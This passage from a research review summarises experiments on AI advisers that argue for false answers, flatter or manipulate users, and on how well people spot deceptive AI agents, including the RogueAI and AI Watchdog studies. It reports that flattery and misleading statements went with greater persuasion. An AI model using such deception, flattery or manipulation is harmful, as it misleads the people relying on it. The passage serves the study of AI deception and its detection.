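| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Every switch in this table was from a right answer to a wrong one, and only about 3% of students would have switched by chance. Feedback made students less likely to be misled by the unhelpful assistant, but more likely to be misled by the helpful one when it finally argued for something false. Two thirds of the students who had feedback and the helpful assistant gave up a right answer they had felt sure of. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

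Conversations were more persuasive than hints in every row, whether or not the assistant's record was good. When students had feedback, a good record multiplied the odds of persuasion by about eight in conversations and five for hints, but the difference between these effects was not significant. Students seem to have learned whether the assistant's recommendations were a valid cue, as in the lens model, and a bare hint was enough for that.

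In an older test with 1,192 people, false advice was also more effective when it came with reasons. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) used GPT-3 to write false explanations of why news headlines were true or false.

### Human advisers

In Experiment 4, 263 US adults recruited online got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. Everyone received feedback, and the adviser's record was either helpful or mixed. Participants had felt sure of their original answers to all five questions.

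In the final chat, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a helpful record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5 was also more persuasive before either adviser had a record. When the adviser disagreed in the first chat, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of people, compared with 50% for human advisers.

Human advisers may have gained little from a good record because they gave bad reasons for right answers. They had to defend whatever answer the researchers assigned, even if they did not know why it was right. In 35% of chats where they defended a right answer, they supported it with a false claim, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. GPT-5 did this in about 5% of such chats. People's beliefs about AI may also have contributed, since 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 recognized it as an AI system.

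### Prior knowledge and false arguments

People did resist some false arguments. In the first chat of Experiments 1 and 2, GPT-4.5 persuaded 84% of the students it disagreed with when its position was true and 57% when it was false. Converting these rates to an AUC in the same way as for lies gives about 0.72, much higher than the 0.56 for judging lies.

The difference could come from the wording, if false arguments sound less convincing, or from what students already knew. The final chat of Experiment 1 suggests that it came from what they knew. The same model argued under the same instructions, but students were unsure of their answers, and it persuaded 76% of them when its position was true and 82% when it was false. If students could recognize false arguments from their wording alone, those arguments should have persuaded unsure students less often than true ones did.

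In the final chat of Experiment 4, when people again felt sure of their answers, true positions regained their advantage over false ones. Human advisers persuaded 65% of people when arguing for true positions and 33% when arguing for false ones. GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Jones and colleagues combined the four experiments to estimate how the advantage of truth depends on confidence. It was about one percentage point for people with 50% confidence in their original answer and 17 points for people with 90%. Most of the change came from people who were right to begin with. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's success rate fell from 82% to 60%. For people who were wrong at first, it fell only from 83% to 77%. People who are right and confident often know why they are right, and can use that reason to resist a false argument.

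However, users may need to see an argument before their knowledge helps them tell true positions from false ones. In the first four chats of Experiment 3, students without feedback accepted 81% of true positions and 48% of false ones when the assistant disagreed with them. With bare hints, they accepted 25% of true positions and 32% of false ones. A conversation gave them claims to compare with what they knew.

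Sometimes the AI adviser also plainly admitted that it was wrong. Advisers gave up their position in 8% of the chats where they defended a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where they defended a true one. Without these chats, the overall advantage of truth was slightly smaller and just short of statistical significance, but it still grew with people's confidence.

General knowledge of a subject did not seem to help. Students who reported more study of physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade on those subjects, though students who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade.

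A second study suggests that prior knowledge matters more than wording. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz with two options per question and earned rewards for right answers. For 354 of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer to about half of the questions and the wrong answer to the rest. These participants chose Claude's answer 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong.

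People distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost as well without Claude. Those who took the quiz alone chose the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%, a gap of 40 points, compared with 43 points for people who had Claude. If Claude's arguments had sounded different when they were false, and people had noticed, their overall accuracy should have improved. The rates imply that it was about 71%, almost the same as for people on their own.

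### Spotting an error without losing trust

In Experiment 2, students who rejected a false claim did not become more skeptical of the assistant that had made it. They had some sense of its quality, since they later rated how often it had been wrong at 3.0 out of 7 for the helpful assistant and 4.0 for the unhelpful one. Yet they had followed the advice of both equally often in the final chat. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

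The people who took the quiz with Claude grew more skeptical. Their acceptance of its false arguments fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while their acceptance of its true ones did not change significantly. After staying at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they also followed Claude less often (61% of the time, compared with 73%). Human persuaders lost no influence in the same situation.

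### Telling error from intent

GPT-4.5 gave wrong answers because the researchers had told it to. In Experiment 1, students rated how likely it was that the assistant had made errors, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. For the unhelpful assistant, the averages were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The two ratings were also nearly equal for the mixed assistant (4.9 and 4.9) and the helpful one (4.3 and 4.2).

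Students therefore noticed that something was wrong but could not tell whether it was accidental or deliberate. They may have been more suspicious than ordinary users, because the consent form disclosed that the study involved some deception. Whether the errors are deliberate affects what a user should do next. An assistant that makes unintended mistakes about physics may still be trustworthy on other subjects, but one that someone has set up to mislead may be least trustworthy where the user has the most to lose.

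People often miss an assistant's hidden motive. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants made financial decisions with help from a neutral AI agent or one of two manipulative ones. Between 79% and 87% found the manipulative agents helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral one. Without being asked, 13% of the people with one manipulative agent and 29% of those with the other mentioned signs of a hidden motive, while nobody with the neutral agent did. On emotional problems, such comments were rarer, and their rate did not differ significantly between agents.

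### Which words went with persuasion

Jones and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 3,563 conversations from their experiments for 14 features, such as calculations, analogies and flattery. When an AI adviser disagreed with someone, it was more likely to persuade them if it used flattery or misleading statements, even after the researchers accounted for the other features. The odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when the adviser's first message contained flattery. This does not show that flattery persuades people, since an adviser may flatter someone who already seems ready to agree. GPT-5 flattered people far less often than GPT-4.5 did and was still very persuasive.

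AI advisers argued somewhat differently when their position was false. They used fewer calculations and more often began by granting the other person's point, as in "I see why you'd think that." But they also did this in many conversations where they were right, so it would be a weak cue.

Hedging was not among the 14 features, and the experiments did not vary it. GPT-4.5 was also instructed never to change its answer, which gave it little reason to express doubt. An assistant that makes honest mistakes might hedge some of them, so the results show more about how people respond to determined persuasion than to ordinary errors.

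The setting was unusual in other ways. Experiments 1 to 3 used students at one American university, who earned nothing for right answers. In Experiment 1 the average chat lasted just over a minute, and everyone had only five chats in a single session. Experiment 4 showed that adults using a newer model also learn from feedback, but it had no group without feedback.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues did measure hedges in the quiz study, but they did not vary them either. Claude hedged less than the human persuaders. The frequency of hedges did not predict whether people followed the advice, but words for extremes, such as "completely" and "totally," did. This is only a correlation, and the researchers counted words without checking how the persuaders used them.

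### Choosing between a truthful and a deceptive agent

Participants in these experiments had to answer questions, and most were not looking for a liar. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), finding the liar was the whole task. Visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two AI agents about a fictional crime, such as a stolen password. Both agents were versions of GPT-4.1, one instructed to tell the truth and the other permitted to lie. Players could ask each agent up to four questions and then had to shut down the deceptive one.

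Players chose correctly in 56.6% of 415 games, compared with 50% for guessing. Because they picked one of a pair in each game, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57, almost the same as for judging lies.

The agents' wording contained more information than this. The deceptive agent hedged in 30% of its answers and the truthful one in 17%. The deceptive agent also asked the player a question three times as often, and its answers were slightly shorter. A hedge in a single answer is a weak cue (AUC about 0.57), but a simple statistical formula that combined these features across each game identified the deceptive agent 75.6% of the time, about as well as similar formulas detect human lies.

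The formula had an advantage over the players because the researchers built it from games in which they knew which agent was deceptive. Players had to work out what to look for, and the player strategies that the researchers identified tested the agents' claims rather than their wording. In 65% of games, players asked both agents many of the same questions, but this did not significantly improve their choices. Players who asked all eight questions did no better than average. The wording cues may also be specific to GPT-4.1 and its instructions, so a user could not assume that another assistant hedges more when it is lying.

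Manipulation is even harder to notice when people haven't been asked to look for a culprit. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with an assistant scripted to manipulate them at ten points, for example through flattery or a biased description of two hotels. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the ten. Some may have noticed more than they flagged.

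People who had no help followed 72% of the suggestions that came with manipulation. A separate program showed another group a warning, which they could dismiss, whenever it detected manipulation. This group followed 54% of the suggestions, although they did not flag significantly more messages. Following a suggestion was not always a mistake, but one of the two hotels had lower ratings and a higher price. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who saw the warnings.
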